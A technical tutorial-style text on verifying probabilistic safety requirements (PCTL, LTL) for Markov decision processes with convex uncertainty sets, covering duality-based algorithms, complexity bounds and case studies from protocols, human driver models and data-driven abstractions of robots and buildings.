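A robust plan comes with one number, such as the 89.6% chance of reaching the goal that the long route guarantees. Safety rules are usually true-or-false statements that can involve several events and deadlines. Hansson and Jonsson published a formal language for such statements, probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), in 1994. Model checking is the automatic procedure for deciding whether a model satisfies a PCTL statement.

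### Requirements in PCTL

The robot's operator might write:

- $P_{\le 0.15}[\mathrm{F}\ \text{crash}]$: the probability of ever crashing is at most 15%.
- $P_{\ge 0.85}[\neg\text{recovery}\ \mathrm{U}\ \text{goal}]$: with probability at least 85%, the robot reaches the goal without entering the recovery area first.
- $P_{\ge 0.9}[\mathrm{F}^{\le 2}\ \text{goal}]$: with probability at least 90%, the robot reaches the goal within two steps.

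F stands for "eventually", U for "until", X for "in the next step" and ¬ for "not". A probability requirement is either true or false in each state, so one requirement can appear inside another.

A state of a convex MDP satisfies $P_{\ge p}[\psi]$ if $\psi$ has probability at least $p$ under every policy and every choice by nature. Checking this therefore requires finding the worst policy, rather than the best one as in planning. With the Hoeffding intervals and both routes open, the worst-case probability of a crash is 29.9%, which violates the first requirement. If the operator closes the short route, that probability falls to 10.4% and the requirement holds. The second requirement then also holds, at 86.2%, but the third narrowly fails, at 89.6%.

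Even without a deadline, the result of a check can depend on whether nature chooses the probabilities once or at every visit. Suppose a step leads to A with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and otherwise to B, and the requirement is that at least one outcome has a probability of 0.5 or more. Every fixed model satisfies this, because two probabilities that add up to 1 can't both be below 0.5. The requirement fails under a dynamic nature, which can give A a probability of 0.4 when A is checked and B a probability of 0.4 when B is checked. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2006), in *Model-Checking Markov Chains in the presence of Uncertainties*, point out that such differences arise only in requirements with at least two probability operators.

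If a convex MDP satisfies one of the three requirements above, so does every model in its sets, and therefore the true model at the chosen confidence level. This doesn't hold for every PCTL formula, because "not $\varphi$" is true wherever $\varphi$ is false. On the short route the chance of reaching the goal is between 70.1% and 100%, so the convex MDP violates $P_{\ge 0.85}[\mathrm{F}\ \text{goal}]$ and satisfies its negation. But the true chance may be 94.8%, and then the negation is false for the real robot. To prove that the chance is below 85%, the operator has to write $P_{<0.85}[\mathrm{F}\ \text{goal}]$, which also has to hold for every model.

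"If $\varphi$ then $\chi$" means "not $\varphi$, or $\chi$", so implications have the same problem. Checking an upper bound on the chance of reaching a state that satisfies some guarantee can also go wrong, because the check may recognise too few such states and therefore underestimate the chance of reaching one.

### Working from the inside out

The algorithm of Puggelli and colleagues evaluates the innermost parts of a formula first and records which states satisfy each part. Suppose only the long route is open and the operator requires

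$$P_{\ge 0.88}\big[\,P_{\ge 0.7}[\mathrm{F}\ \text{goal}]\ \ \mathrm{U}\ \ \text{goal}\,\big].$$

The formula requires that, with probability at least 88%, the robot reaches the goal and, at every point before that, still has at least a 70% chance of getting there. The 70% requirement holds at the start (0.896) and at the goal, but not in the recovery area (0.680), so trips through the recovery area don't count toward the 88%. The worst-case probability of reaching the goal directly is 0.862, which is below 88%, so the formula is false.

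The requirement would hold under the nominal model, because the probability of 0.80 from the recovery area is high enough and the total is 0.940. It would also hold with the Clopper–Pearson intervals, which guarantee at least 0.713 from the recovery area and 0.919 overall. Whether a requirement passes can therefore depend on the statistical method applied to the same logs.

The algorithm handles "not" and "and" with operations on sets of states, but a probability operator takes more work. For an upper bound such as $P_{\le p}$, the algorithm computes the highest probability over all policies and models, and for a lower bound, the lowest. It first searches the graph of possible transitions for states where the probability must be 0 or 1 and fixes their values. It then computes the probabilities for the remaining states by optimisation.

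### One program for all the states

Let $x_s$ be the highest probability of ever crashing from state $s$. In an ordinary MDP, a linear program finds these numbers. It minimises the sum of all the $x_s$, subject to

$$x_s \ge \sum_j p_j\, x_j$$

for every undecided state $s$ and each of its actions, where $p$ is the action's distribution over next states. The constraints keep $x_s$ from falling below what any action can produce, and the minimisation removes any excess.

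In a convex MDP, nature picks $p$ as well, so the constraint becomes

$$x_s \ge \max_{p \in \mathcal{F}_s^a} \sum_j p_j\, x_j .$$

This amounts to a separate linear constraint for every distribution in the set, and there are infinitely many. Puggelli and colleagues get rid of them by duality. The dual of a maximisation problem is a minimisation problem in new variables. Each of its feasible solutions gives an upper bound on the maximum, and for these sets the lowest upper bound equals the maximum. For interval sets, the whole program becomes

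$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_s x_s \\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_s \ \ge\ \theta - \sum_j l_j\,\mu_j + \sum_j u_j\,\nu_j, \\
& x_j = \theta - \mu_j + \nu_j \quad \text{for every next state } j, \\
& \mu_j \ge 0,\quad \nu_j \ge 0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The constraints repeat for every action in every undecided state, with that action's bounds $l$ and $u$ and its own variables $\theta$, $\mu$ and $\nu$. The states decided in advance keep their values of 0 or 1.

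The variable $\theta$ acts as a cut-off. Next states with a crash probability above $\theta$ enter the first constraint with their upper bounds, and those below it enter with their lower bounds. For the long route, the crash probabilities of the next states are 0 for the goal, 0.320 for the recovery area and 1 for a crash. With $\theta = 0.320$, the right side is

$$0.320 - 0.862 \times 0.320 + 0.088 \times 0.680 = 0.104,$$

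the same result as sorting gives. A cut-off of 0.5 gives 0.111, which is also a valid upper bound but not the lowest one. The program doesn't need an instruction to find the best cut-off, because minimising the $x_s$ already pushes each bound down as far as it will go. The inner optimisation can therefore disappear, leaving an ordinary linear program.

Ellipsoidal sets give a second-order cone program, a standard type of convex problem. Likelihood regions give constraints with logarithms. Each set has its own dual, so one program can combine sets of different shapes.

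The substitution works only if the dual's objective is jointly convex in the $x$ values and the dual variables. If it contained a product of the two, for instance, it could be convex in each separately but not jointly. Puggelli and colleagues list joint convexity as an assumption and prove it for the shapes they use, remarking that it can't be guaranteed for arbitrary sets. This is more cautious than necessary. For any fixed distribution $p$, the standard (Lagrangian) dual adds up terms that are jointly linear in $x$ and the dual variables. It then takes the maximum over $p$, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. An unusual set may still lack a usable formula for that maximum.

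Value iteration is an alternative to solving one large program. *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (Wu and Koutsoukos, 2007) had already shown that value iteration with intervals converges for reachability without discounting.

### Verifying a policy is easier than finding one

The single program requires the policy and nature to both maximize or both minimize the same quantity. Finding the safest policy would instead require $x_s$ to equal the smallest of several maxima, one per action, and that condition isn't convex. Fixing the policy first avoids the problem because it leaves only nature's choices to optimize.

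This gap may be unavoidable. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studies discounted rewards when linear inequalities define the sets. If the sets are rectangular by state and action, deciding whether any policy achieves a given guarantee is in NP, since one can guess a policy and evaluate it in polynomial time. The problem is also at least as hard as solving parity games, which are two-player games on graphs with no known polynomial-time algorithm. The proof uses games in which an opponent picks the next state directly, which are robust MDPs whose sets contain every distribution over the possible next states.

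The difference may be small in practice. Pérez also proves that robust policy iteration takes polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. For sets that are rectangular only by state, the best known upper bound is PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

### How the complexity bound fell

Sen and colleagues checked interval models by replacing each set with its corners. Each corner becomes an action of an ordinary MDP, which existing methods can check. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the size of the model, and the earlier set with 20 outcomes would become 184,756 actions. The method gives only a PSPACE upper bound on the problem's complexity.

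Chatterjee, Sen and Henzinger (2008) lowered the bound to co-NP in *Model-Checking ω-Regular Properties of Interval Markov Chains*. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For a requirement on a single probability, the proof can be a list of one corner for each state, and an ordinary Markov chain calculation then confirms the violation. Finding the right corners could still take exponential time.

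Duality removes the need to find or list the corners. The set with 20 outcomes adds 41 variables to the program, and the whole program grows only polynomially with the model. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the verification problem can be too. For curved sets, a solver finds the probabilities only to within a chosen error, in time polynomial in the model's size and the logarithm of the required precision. If the true value is closer to the threshold than this error, the verdict may be wrong.

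Chen, Han and Kwiatkowska (2013) published a polynomial bound for intervals before Puggelli and colleagues did, in *On the complexity of model checking interval-valued discrete time Markov chains*, which appeared online in January of the same year. They keep the program with one constraint per corner but never write it out, because their solver, the ellipsoid method, only needs a routine that takes proposed values and returns a violated constraint or confirms that there is none. For each state, a small linear program over the intervals does this. Chen and colleagues also prove that the problem is as hard as any that can be solved in polynomial time. Puggelli and colleagues extended the result to other convex shapes and produced a single program for an off-the-shelf solver.

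Both results assume a dynamic nature. The worst-case probability of reaching a goal is the same under a static nature, so checking a single reachability requirement is no harder. For PCTL as a whole, Chen and colleagues show that a static nature makes checking at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a given number, a problem that nobody has proved to be in NP.

Deadlines make verification slower. In a Markov chain with known probabilities, one can compute the probabilities after 1,000 steps by repeatedly squaring the transition matrix, which takes about 14 matrix multiplications. In a convex MDP, nature can choose a different matrix at each step, so the calculation must go through all 1,000 steps one at a time. The algorithm is called pseudo-polynomial because its running time grows in proportion to the deadline $k$, while writing $k$ down takes only about $\log_2 k$ binary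 digits. In practice, deadlines are usually small enough that the model's size affects the running time more.

### Transitions that may be impossible

On the short route, the Hoeffding intervals for the probabilities of reaching the recovery area and of crashing both start at 0. This violates the assumption in Puggelli and colleagues' graph search that all distributions in a set allow the same transitions.

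The delivery robot's results are still correct, but a model with loops can go wrong. Suppose a robot keeps trying a door that opens with a probability $p$ between 0 and 0.3 at each attempt. The program for the lowest chance of getting through maximises $x$ subject to

$$x \le p + (1-p)\,x \quad \text{for every permitted } p.$$

When $p = 0$, this requires only $x \le x$, and when $p > 0$, it requires $x \le 1$. The program returns 1, but nature can keep the door shut forever, so the correct answer is 0.

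An algorithm can avoid the error by first finding every state from which nature and an unfavourable policy can avoid the goal forever:

1. Start with all the states except the goal.
2. Discard a state if none of its actions lets nature keep all the probability inside the remaining set. Nature can do so only if every transition out of the set has a lower bound of 0 and the upper bounds inside the set add up to at least 1.
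3. Repeat until there is nothing left to discard, and fix the remaining states' values at 0.

This step takes polynomial time and needs no artificial lower limit on the probabilities. Chen and colleagues allow lower bounds of 0, but their printed program omits the step and would return 1 for the door. Including it doesn't affect their complexity result. The program for the highest probability of a crash doesn't have this problem, because it minimises the values, so a loop can't keep them too high.

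Data can also show that a transition is possible without giving any positive lower bound. If the door has opened once, $p$ can't be 0, but it could be arbitrarily small. *Qualitative reachability for open interval Markov chains* studies intervals like this, which exclude an endpoint, and asks when a probability is exactly 0 or 1. For other probabilities, slides by Sproston report that including the endpoints gives an arbitrarily close approximation. This is because a dynamic nature can keep reducing $p$. If $p$ is 0.005 at the first attempt and halves at each later one, the total chance of getting through stays below 1%. Under a static nature, $p$ is fixed and the robot would eventually get through with certainty, so including 0 would change the worst case from 1 to 0.

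### A protocol with one unreliable coin

Puggelli and colleagues tested their algorithm on standard PRISM examples and reported two of them in detail. In the first, several processes have to agree on a value, 1 or 2. Each process repeatedly flips a coin, moves a shared counter up or down by one and reads the counter. It chooses 1 once the counter reaches $nR$ and 2 once it reaches $-nR$, where $n$ is the number of processes and $R$ is set by the designer. A larger $R$ means more flips but makes the processes less likely to choose different values.

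The researchers computed the lowest probability that every process finishes with the value 1, over all orders in which the processes can take turns. With fair coins, this probability is provably at least $(R-1)/2R$, which is 0.25 for $R=2$ and approaches 0.5 as $R$ grows. They then made one process unreliable by letting the probability of each side of its coin vary from $0.5(1-u)$ to $0.5(1+u)$.

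With four processes and $u = 0$, the computed probability rises with the design parameter $R$, as intended. With $u = 0.01$, which allows one coin's probability to range from 0.495 to 0.505, the effect soon reverses and the computed probability falls as $R$ increases. With $u = 0.15$, it quickly drops to 0.

Puggelli and colleagues suggest that a larger $R$ gives the faulty process more opportunities to interfere. A simple random walk supports this. If the faulty process makes a quarter of the flips and its coin moves the counter up with probability 0.495, the counter has a 49% chance of reaching $4R$ before $-4R$ when $R=2$, but a 29% chance when $R=44$.

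In the random walk, though, the counter reaches the opposite threshold in all the other runs, so the processes would agree on 2. Puggelli and colleagues interpret the decline as a loss of agreement and warn of denial-of-service attacks. Their formula counts only runs that end with every process on 1, so it can't distinguish disagreement from agreement on 2. The experiment shows that one process can steer the outcome while staying within 1% of a fair coin, but it doesn't establish that the process can prevent agreement.

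The protocol also served as a speed test, with a limit of one hour:

| Processes | $R$ | States plus transitions | Convex program | PRISM | PARAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 764 | 0.02 s | 0.01 s | 22.8 s |
| 2 | 7 | 2,604 | 0.1 s | 0.09 s | 657 s |
| 2 | 128 | 47,132 | 2.1 s | 196 s | over 1 h |
| 4 | 2 | 97,888 | 8.3 s | 1 s | over 1 h |
| 4 | 32 | 1,262,688 | 1,341 s | 2,047 s | over 1 h |
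| 4 | 44 | 1,979,488 | 2,689 s | over 1 h | over 1 h |
| 6 | 4 | 14,211,904 | over 1 h | 1,860 s | over 1 h |

The three tools solve different problems. PRISM checked a model with exactly known probabilities. PARAM derived a formula for the result in terms of the unknown parameters, which contains more information than the worst case. The comparison with PRISM still shows that uncertainty needn't make verification much slower.

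PRISM's iterative method needs more passes when $R$ is large because the counter keeps moving up and down for longer, while the time for the convex program depends mostly on the size of the model. So the convex program is almost 100 times faster for two processes with $R = 128$, but it fails on the largest model, which PRISM completes in 31 minutes. The size of the program grows linearly with the size of the model, but the solver's running time grows faster than linearly in the tests with four processes.

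### A new device looks for an address

The second case study uses the ZeroConf protocol again. A new device picks one of 65,024 addresses at random and sends the other devices a message to check whether it is taken. If it receives no reply, it keeps the address, so a lost message can leave two devices with the same address. Puggelli and colleagues computed the highest probability that the new device fails to obtain a unique address before a deadline.

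They first made only the rate of message loss uncertain, using likelihood regions of different sizes. The failure probability rose to as much as about ten times its nominal value. Their "confidence level" is the reverse of the usual one, since it equals 1 when the set contains only the estimate. They calculate it from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, although a message that is either lost or received requires only one. At the usual 95% level, this makes the size $\gamma$ of the region 56% larger than necessary, so the reported increases are conservative.

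Next, they added an interval for the probability of picking a free address, fixed the deadline at 25 time units, and varied the number of devices from 10 to 100. In their most conservative scenario, the failure probability was up to about 15 times the nominal value.

Such large factors are easier to reach when the nominal probability is small. With ten devices on the network, the new one picks a taken address with probability 0.015%. Reducing the probability of a free address by 0.1% raises this to 0.115%, or 7.5 times as much. The increases also depend on interval widths that the researchers chose as illustrations rather than estimated from data. The case studies therefore show how sensitive the two protocols are to given amounts of uncertainty, but not how uncertain the probabilities are in real networks. A later study of human drivers derived its uncertainty sets from data.

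### Requirements that need a memory

PCTL can't express some useful requirements, such as the probability that a robot keeps returning to its charger forever. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can describe this because it combines temporal operators freely along a path and applies a probability only to the whole formula. In *Robust Control of Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Wolff, Topcu and Murray (2012) look for the policy with the highest guaranteed probability of satisfying an LTL formula.

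Their method first translates the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the states along a path and tracks progress. For "collect the key, then reach the door", the automaton needs three memory states: no key yet, key collected, and done. A requirement about repetition also needs a rule for infinite paths. A Rabin automaton, a common choice, specifies which of its states must recur forever and which must eventually stop appearing.

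The second step combines the automaton with the MDP into a product whose states are pairs $(s,q)$ of a system state and a memory state. The automaton involves no chance, so the uncertainty sets carry over unchanged. A policy on the product can choose different actions in the same corridor depending on whether the robot has the key.

For requirements on infinite paths, the method then looks for groups of product states in which the robot can stay forever, visiting every state infinitely often and satisfying the automaton's rule. Once the robot is in such a group, it can satisfy the formula with probability 1, so the remaining problem is to reach one. The groups depend on which transitions are possible. If a transition's probability has a lower bound of 0, the transition can be impossible in some models, and a group that relies on it may not exist in those models.

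The last step is a robust recursion:

$$V(s,q) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{F}_s^a} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V\big(s', \delta(q,s')\big),$$

where $\delta(q,s')$ is the automaton's new memory state after it reads $s'$, and $V = 1$ inside the accepting groups. This is the robust Bellman equation on the larger model, with no reward term. Before solving it, Wolff and colleagues transform the product so that it satisfies the conditions for stochastic shortest-path problems, a class of undiscounted problems for which dynamic programming is known to work. For a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best guarantee, Wolff and colleagues find that robustness multiplies the computation by a factor on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

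The automaton can add far more computation than the uncertainty does. Puggelli and colleagues point out that its size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and that the method allows only one probability operator. PCTL allows these operators to be nested, and checking a PCTL formula takes time proportional to its length. For short formulas, though, the automaton is often small.

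In the product, nature can also choose probabilities based on the memory state. If meeting the requirement means the same action must lead to one place first and another later, nature can change that action's probabilities in between. The guarantee can then fall below the worst result of any fixed model, as in the earlier two-step example.

### Progress since 2013

Model size limited the original algorithm. *Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs* (Hashemi, Hatefi and Krčál, 2014) addresses this by merging states that don't have to be kept separate when checking PCTL formulas. Finding these states takes time polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the number of uncertain branches at a state. In the paper's case study, a large model had few such branches and shrank substantially.

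Chatterjee and colleagues had settled much of the complexity theory of interval models for requirements beyond PCTL by 2008. However, *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains* (2018) notes that they gave no efficient way to compute the lowest and highest probabilities of satisfying a requirement. It focuses on these bounds for ω-regular properties, which include everything LTL can express. In *Specification-guided verification and abstraction refinement of mixed-monotone stochastic systems*, Dutreix and Coogan (2021) apply interval Markov chains to systems with continuous states and use the requirement to decide where the finite model needs more detail.

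In *LTL Model Checking of Interval Markov Chains*, Benedikt, Lenhardt and Worrell look for values of the unknown probabilities that make an ω-regular requirement as likely as possible. They give new complexity bounds and a method based on expectation maximisation that improves a candidate solution step by step.

*Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with convex uncertainties in PRISM* (Puggelli, 2014) describes a plan to build the algorithm into PRISM through Google's Summer of Code programme. Ten years later, the established tools still had little support for sets other than intervals. An operator who wants to check a requirement with likelihood regions may therefore have to write the convex program themselves or use the looser intervals.

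## Learned models of dynamics and of people

The delivery robot's logs record a short list of outcomes that an operator can count, but many learned models do not produce such a list. A model of a driver predicts steering angles, and a model of a drone predicts its next position and speed. To use either one in a convex MDP, someone has to define the states, assign probabilities to the transitions between them, and make the uncertainty sets wide enough to cover the model's errors.

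### Drivers in a simulator

*Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2014) models human drivers from data collected in CarSim, a commercial car simulator. Several subjects drove four courses, which gave over an hour of training data. A phone app distracted them with calls and texts to answer, and a Kinect sensor tracked their posture. The researchers recorded the steering angle every 30 milliseconds.

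They formed states by grouping similar moments of driving with k-means clustering. They made 50 clusters based on the next four seconds of road (its edges and curvature, any obstacles, and the car's position in its lane). They then split each into three by the positions of the driver's wrists, elbows and shoulders over the previous two seconds. For each of the 150 clusters, they collected the steering angles of the following 1.2 seconds and fed them into a simplified vehicle model travelling at about 60 miles per hour, or about 32 metres in that time.

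In the paper's main example, the resulting trajectories end in the left lane, in the right lane or off the road. The fraction ending in each place estimates the probability of that transition. Linking clusters along a road gives a convex Markov chain, which is a convex MDP without actions. The test road ran straight, turned right, turned left and ran straight again, and one version had an obstacle before the first turn. In the model, a driver stays either attentive or distracted for the whole manoeuvre.

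Using Puggelli and colleagues' algorithm, the researchers computed the lowest and highest probabilities of four events for three drivers:

- leaving the road
- finishing without swerving
- finishing without ever leaving the right lane
- finishing without braking

The obstacle made all three drivers more likely to leave the road. Distraction did too, although the size of its effect varied between drivers. The models also captured individual habits. One driver often ended up in the left lane, and another rarely braked.

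The choice of uncertainty set also affected the computed probability of leaving the road. The probability was significantly lower without uncertainty sets than with them. Intervals gave the highest values, and likelihood regions fell in between. As the confidence level rose from 60% to 99%, the worst-case probability of leaving the road fell. This is because, as in the ZeroConf study, a higher confidence level produces smaller uncertainty sets, the reverse of the usual relationship, so the worst case must improve regardless of the data.

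Their interval for an estimated probability $p_0$ at confidence level $CL$ is

$$[\,CL \cdot p_0,\ (2-CL)\cdot p_0\,].$$

At 95% confidence, an estimate of 10% becomes an interval of 9.5% to 10.5%, however many trajectories produced it. A Clopper–Pearson interval would run from 1.2% to 31.7% if 2 of 20 trajectories left the road, and from 8.7% to 11.4% if 200 of 2,000 did. The likelihood regions don't shrink with more data either, because their formula, as printed, uses fractions in place of counts. Applied to counts, the formula would give a "95%" region that contains the true distribution only about 16% of the time.

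Contrary to what Sadigh and colleagues suggest, a developer can't use the plot of results against confidence levels to judge whether the data are sufficient, because the number of trajectories doesn't determine the size of the sets. The finding that distraction makes leaving the road more likely is better supported, since it held at every confidence level they tried. They didn't compare the computed probabilities with new drives, though, so the study shows how to build and check such a model but not how accurate it is.

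Researchers have begun to fit similar chains to agents built on large language models. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes each moment of an agent's run by which of the conditions in a safety property hold, then counts the moves between these descriptions to build a Markov chain with a PAC bound on its error. But the agent's next action can depend on everything in its context, and the counts alone can't show whether the chosen conditions capture enough of it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists *ProbGuard* as the only study on probabilistic safety among those it includes, and none of them checks agents' plans against PCTL requirements.

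### Dividing a continuous space into cells

In the driver study, the lanes provided a natural list of outcomes. A robot's position can be any of infinitely many points, so they can't all be listed. The usual solution is an abstraction, a finite model that approximates the continuous system and includes the approximation error in its uncertainty sets.

Take a robot in a corridor that the operator has divided into cells one metre long. The command "forward" moves it two metres, plus a random error spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5 metres. How likely is the robot to move from the cell between 3 and 4 metres to the cell between 5 and 6? From 3.5 metres it always lands in the target cell, but from 3.0 metres it does so only half the time. The transition therefore gets the interval 0.5 to 1, and each cell next to the target gets 0 to 0.5. In general, the bounds for moving from cell $R_i$ to cell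 $R_j$ under action $a$ are

$$l_j = \min_{x \in R_i} \Pr(x' \in R_j \mid x, a), \qquad u_j = \max_{x \in R_i} \Pr(x' \in R_j \mid x, a),$$

where $x$ is the exact starting point and $x'$ the next one.

Suppose the operator learned the effect of "forward" from data, and the prediction can be off by up to 0.1 metres. Before the random error, the robot could be heading for any point between 4.9 and 6.1 metres. The target cell's interval widens to 0.4–1, and its neighbours' intervals widen to 0–0.6. If the error bound holds only with 95% confidence, everything computed from it also holds only with 95% confidence.

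Robust value iteration solves the resulting interval MDP and assigns an action to every cell. To use this policy as a controller, the robot measures its position, looks up the cell it is in and takes the assigned action. No cell may cross the edge of the goal or of an unsafe area, because the model must treat every point in a cell the same way. Everything outside the divided region becomes a single state that counts as failure.

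The guarantee applies to the real robot because, at every point of a cell, the true transition probabilities lie in that cell's uncertainty set. This argument requires a dynamic nature, meaning that the transition probabilities can differ from one visit to the next. The robot may enter the same cell at 3.1 metres on one visit and at 3.6 on the next, so its transition probabilities change even though the law of motion doesn't. Smaller cells reduce the part of the interval's width that comes from this variation, which more data can't do. With cells a quarter of a metre long, the chance of landing between 5 and 6 metres varies by at most 0.25 within any starting cell, instead of 0.5.

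### Random noise and an unknown mass

The intervals also become narrower if each action specifies a target position rather than a distance. If the action is "go to 5.5 metres" instead of "forward two metres", the controller works out the distance from the robot's exact position, so the starting point no longer matters. With the same prediction error of 0.1 metres, the interval for the probability of landing in the target cell is 0.9–1 instead of 0.4–1.

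Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, use actions of this kind for linear systems with both random noise and unknown parameters:

$$x_{k+1} = A(\alpha)\,x_k + B(\alpha)\,u_k + \eta_k.$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the control input, $\eta_k$ is the noise, and $\alpha$ stands for the unknown parameters, such as a drone's mass. The method needs samples of the noise but not its distribution. For the parameters it needs only a convex set of possible values. The construction has five steps:

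1. Fix a nominal value of the parameters and ignore the noise. Make an action available in a cell only if the controller could then reach the action's target from every point of the cell.
2. Compute a set that contains every error that other parameter values could cause.
3. Shift this set by each noise sample. The result is one box per sample, and the box contains the next state for that noise value, whatever the true parameters are.
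4. For each possible next cell, count the boxes that lie entirely inside it and the boxes that at least touch it.
5. Turn the first count into a lower bound on the transition probability and the second into an upper bound, with an allowance for sampling error.

If 700 of 1,000 boxes lie inside a cell and 900 touch it, the interval is 0.7 to 0.9 before adding the allowance for sampling error. More samples reduce that allowance, but narrowing the gap of 0.2 requires learning more about the parameters or, in some cases, changing the cells.

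Badings and colleagues get the upper bound from Hoeffding's inequality and the lower bound from scenario optimisation, a theory of optimising with sampled constraints. The formula for the lower bound is a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound with the permitted error divided once more by the number of samples, so the plain Clopper–Pearson bound would be slightly tighter. They then use a union bound to cover all the intervals. They can use the same noise samples across the whole space because the noise has the same distribution everywhere.

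The method was tested on a drone moving along a line, with a mass between 0.75 and 1.25 kg (nominally 1 kg). The drone has to reach a position of at least 8 within 12 time steps while keeping its speed below 10. The abstraction has 24 × 20 cells, uses 20,000 noise samples and takes about three seconds to solve. The unknown mass matters a great deal at this resolution because each cell is only one unit of speed wide. If the time step is 1, for example, the maximum force of 5 adds 5 units of speed to a 1 kg drone but 6.7 to a 0.75 kg drone, ignoring drag.

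For comparison, the researchers built a second abstraction that fixes the mass at 1 kg. They simulated controllers from both abstractions with different true masses and called a controller unsafe for a starting state if its simulated success rate fell below the computed guarantee. When the true mass was at the edge of the permitted range, the controllers that ignored the uncertainty were unsafe for 6% of starting states. The robust controllers were unsafe for no starting states, even when the true mass was well outside the range.

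The 6% is the share of starting states with a false guarantee, not the share of flights that fail. The experiment also used almost no noise, to isolate the effect of the mass, so the figure doesn't indicate how often such guarantees fail in windy conditions. But the result confirms that sampling the noise can't make up for a wrong parameter. The robust guarantee depends on the range of masses being right, and the method takes that range as given.

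A second benchmark controls the temperature of a five-room building whose radiator output is within 10% of nominal power. Each room must stay within 2.5 °C of 21 °C for 15 steps of 20 minutes. The state has ten variables, the room and radiator temperatures for each room. With 15 × 25 cells per room, a joint model of all five rooms would have about 7.4 trillion cells, and modeling even two rooms together caused a memory error.

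Badings and colleagues therefore modelled each room separately and treated heat from its neighbours as an unknown disturbance. Since every room has to stay between 18.5 and 23.5 °C, two adjacent rooms can differ by at most 5 °C, which limits the disturbance. Computation then grows only linearly with the number of rooms. The method is pessimistic, though, because it allows for the least helpful neighbouring temperatures at every step.

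Dividing a room into finer cells gave better guarantees but took longer to compute, from 5.6 seconds for the coarsest grid to 8 minutes for the finest, which had 70 × 100 cells. On that grid, including the parameter uncertainty increased the number of transitions from 52 million to 82 million and the run time from 5 to 8 minutes.

### When nobody knows the equations

Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, do not assume that the system's equations are known. Their data are triples, each consisting of a state, the input applied there and the next state. The method doesn't require separate measurements of the noise, but the user must supply a Lipschitz constant $L$ such that, under the same noise, two states a distance $d$ apart lead to next states at most $Ld$ apart.

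The method uses this constant to extend each observation to a whole cell. Suppose a sample started at $x_i$ and ended at $x_i^+$. If the system had started at another point $x$ in the cell with the same noise, it would have ended at most $L\|x - x_i\|$ from $x_i^+$. A box around $x_i^+$ with a radius of $L$ times the distance from $x_i$ to the farthest point of the cell therefore contains all these endpoints. The method counts the boxes inside each possible next cell and the boxes touching it, then applies Clopper–Pearson bounds to the two counts.

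The test system was a car that has to cross a maze-like area without hitting anything. With 12 × 12 cells, the guarantees were vacuous. The car's dynamics have $L = 1$, so a sample from the centre of a cell produces a box as wide as the cell, and any other sample produces a wider one. Almost no box fits inside a single cell, so the lower bounds are zero. Nazeri and colleagues solved this by splitting each cell into 2 × 2 or 3 × 3 smaller pieces, called voxels, when computing the boxes. A voxel a third as wide as a cell gives boxes between one third and two thirds of a cell wide, many of which fit inside a single cell.

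With 3 × 3 voxels, the method produced useful guarantees from 200 million samples. The abstraction had 144 states, 827 actions and 8,199 transitions. It took about 72 minutes to build, and PRISM solved it in under a second. Two hundred million samples is a lot for a car whose state is just its position on a plane, but each combination of voxel and input needs its own data. With 1,296 voxels and 121 inputs, each combination gets only about 1,275 samples.

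The stated 95% confidence level needs a correction. Nazeri and colleagues divide the permitted 5% error by 10,000 because the abstraction has fewer than 10,000 transitions. However, each transition's interval combines the intervals of nine voxels, and they use the same data to choose among the 121 inputs for each voxel, so the union bound has to cover about 23 million intervals. Dividing the 5% by 23 million would easily repair the mistake. It would increase the allowance for sampling error by about 30% in a typical interval and by about 60% for a cell that no box touches.

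Cells that no sample reached cause another difficulty. With 1,275 samples and the published error rate, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound for such a cell is 1%. There are more than a hundred such cells, and nature can assign each a probability of up to 1%. The reported abstraction has only about ten possible next states per action, so it apparently omits most of these cells, even though the formula gives each a positive upper bound.

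*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software tool that deals with both problems. The tool counts every interval in the union bound and splits the samples for each cell and input into two independent batches. It uses a small first batch to select the plausible next cells. It then uses the second batch to compute intervals for those cells and a single bound on the probability of ending up anywhere else, which it treats as failure. This keeps the abstraction small, and the guarantee remains valid because the second batch had no influence on which cells were selected.

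DARSY can also group neighbouring cells into blocks and bound the probability of moving to each block. This can improve lower bounds, because a box that crosses the line between two cells lies in neither but may lie inside a block that contains both. It can also improve upper bounds. Nine unreached cells with a bound of 1% each could together receive 9%, while a block containing all nine gets a single bound of about 1%. The uncertainty set is then a polytope instead of a set of intervals. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) proves that bounding clusters in this way gives better guarantees than intervals do with the same cells. The inner problem is only slightly harder, and a small extension of the sorting procedure still solves it.

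The tool requires a simulator that can restart from any chosen state, or real data with the same properties. It still needs the Lipschitz constant. If the true constant is larger than the supplied one, the boxes are too small, and the confidence level doesn't account for this. Estimating the constant from observations requires further assumptions about smoothness. Some systems have no finite constant. For example, two robots can start a millimetre apart and end up in very different places because one just clips a doorpost and the other just clears it.

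### What the error bounds assume

Gaussian processes are a popular way to learn dynamics because they return an uncertainty with every prediction. At each point $x$, the learner supplies a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which is small near the data and grows away from them. The familiar 95% band around the mean isn't enough for an abstraction. It applies to one point at a time, and only if the true function is a typical draw from the assumed prior. An abstraction needs a bound that holds at every point of every cell simultaneously:

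$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for all } x,$$

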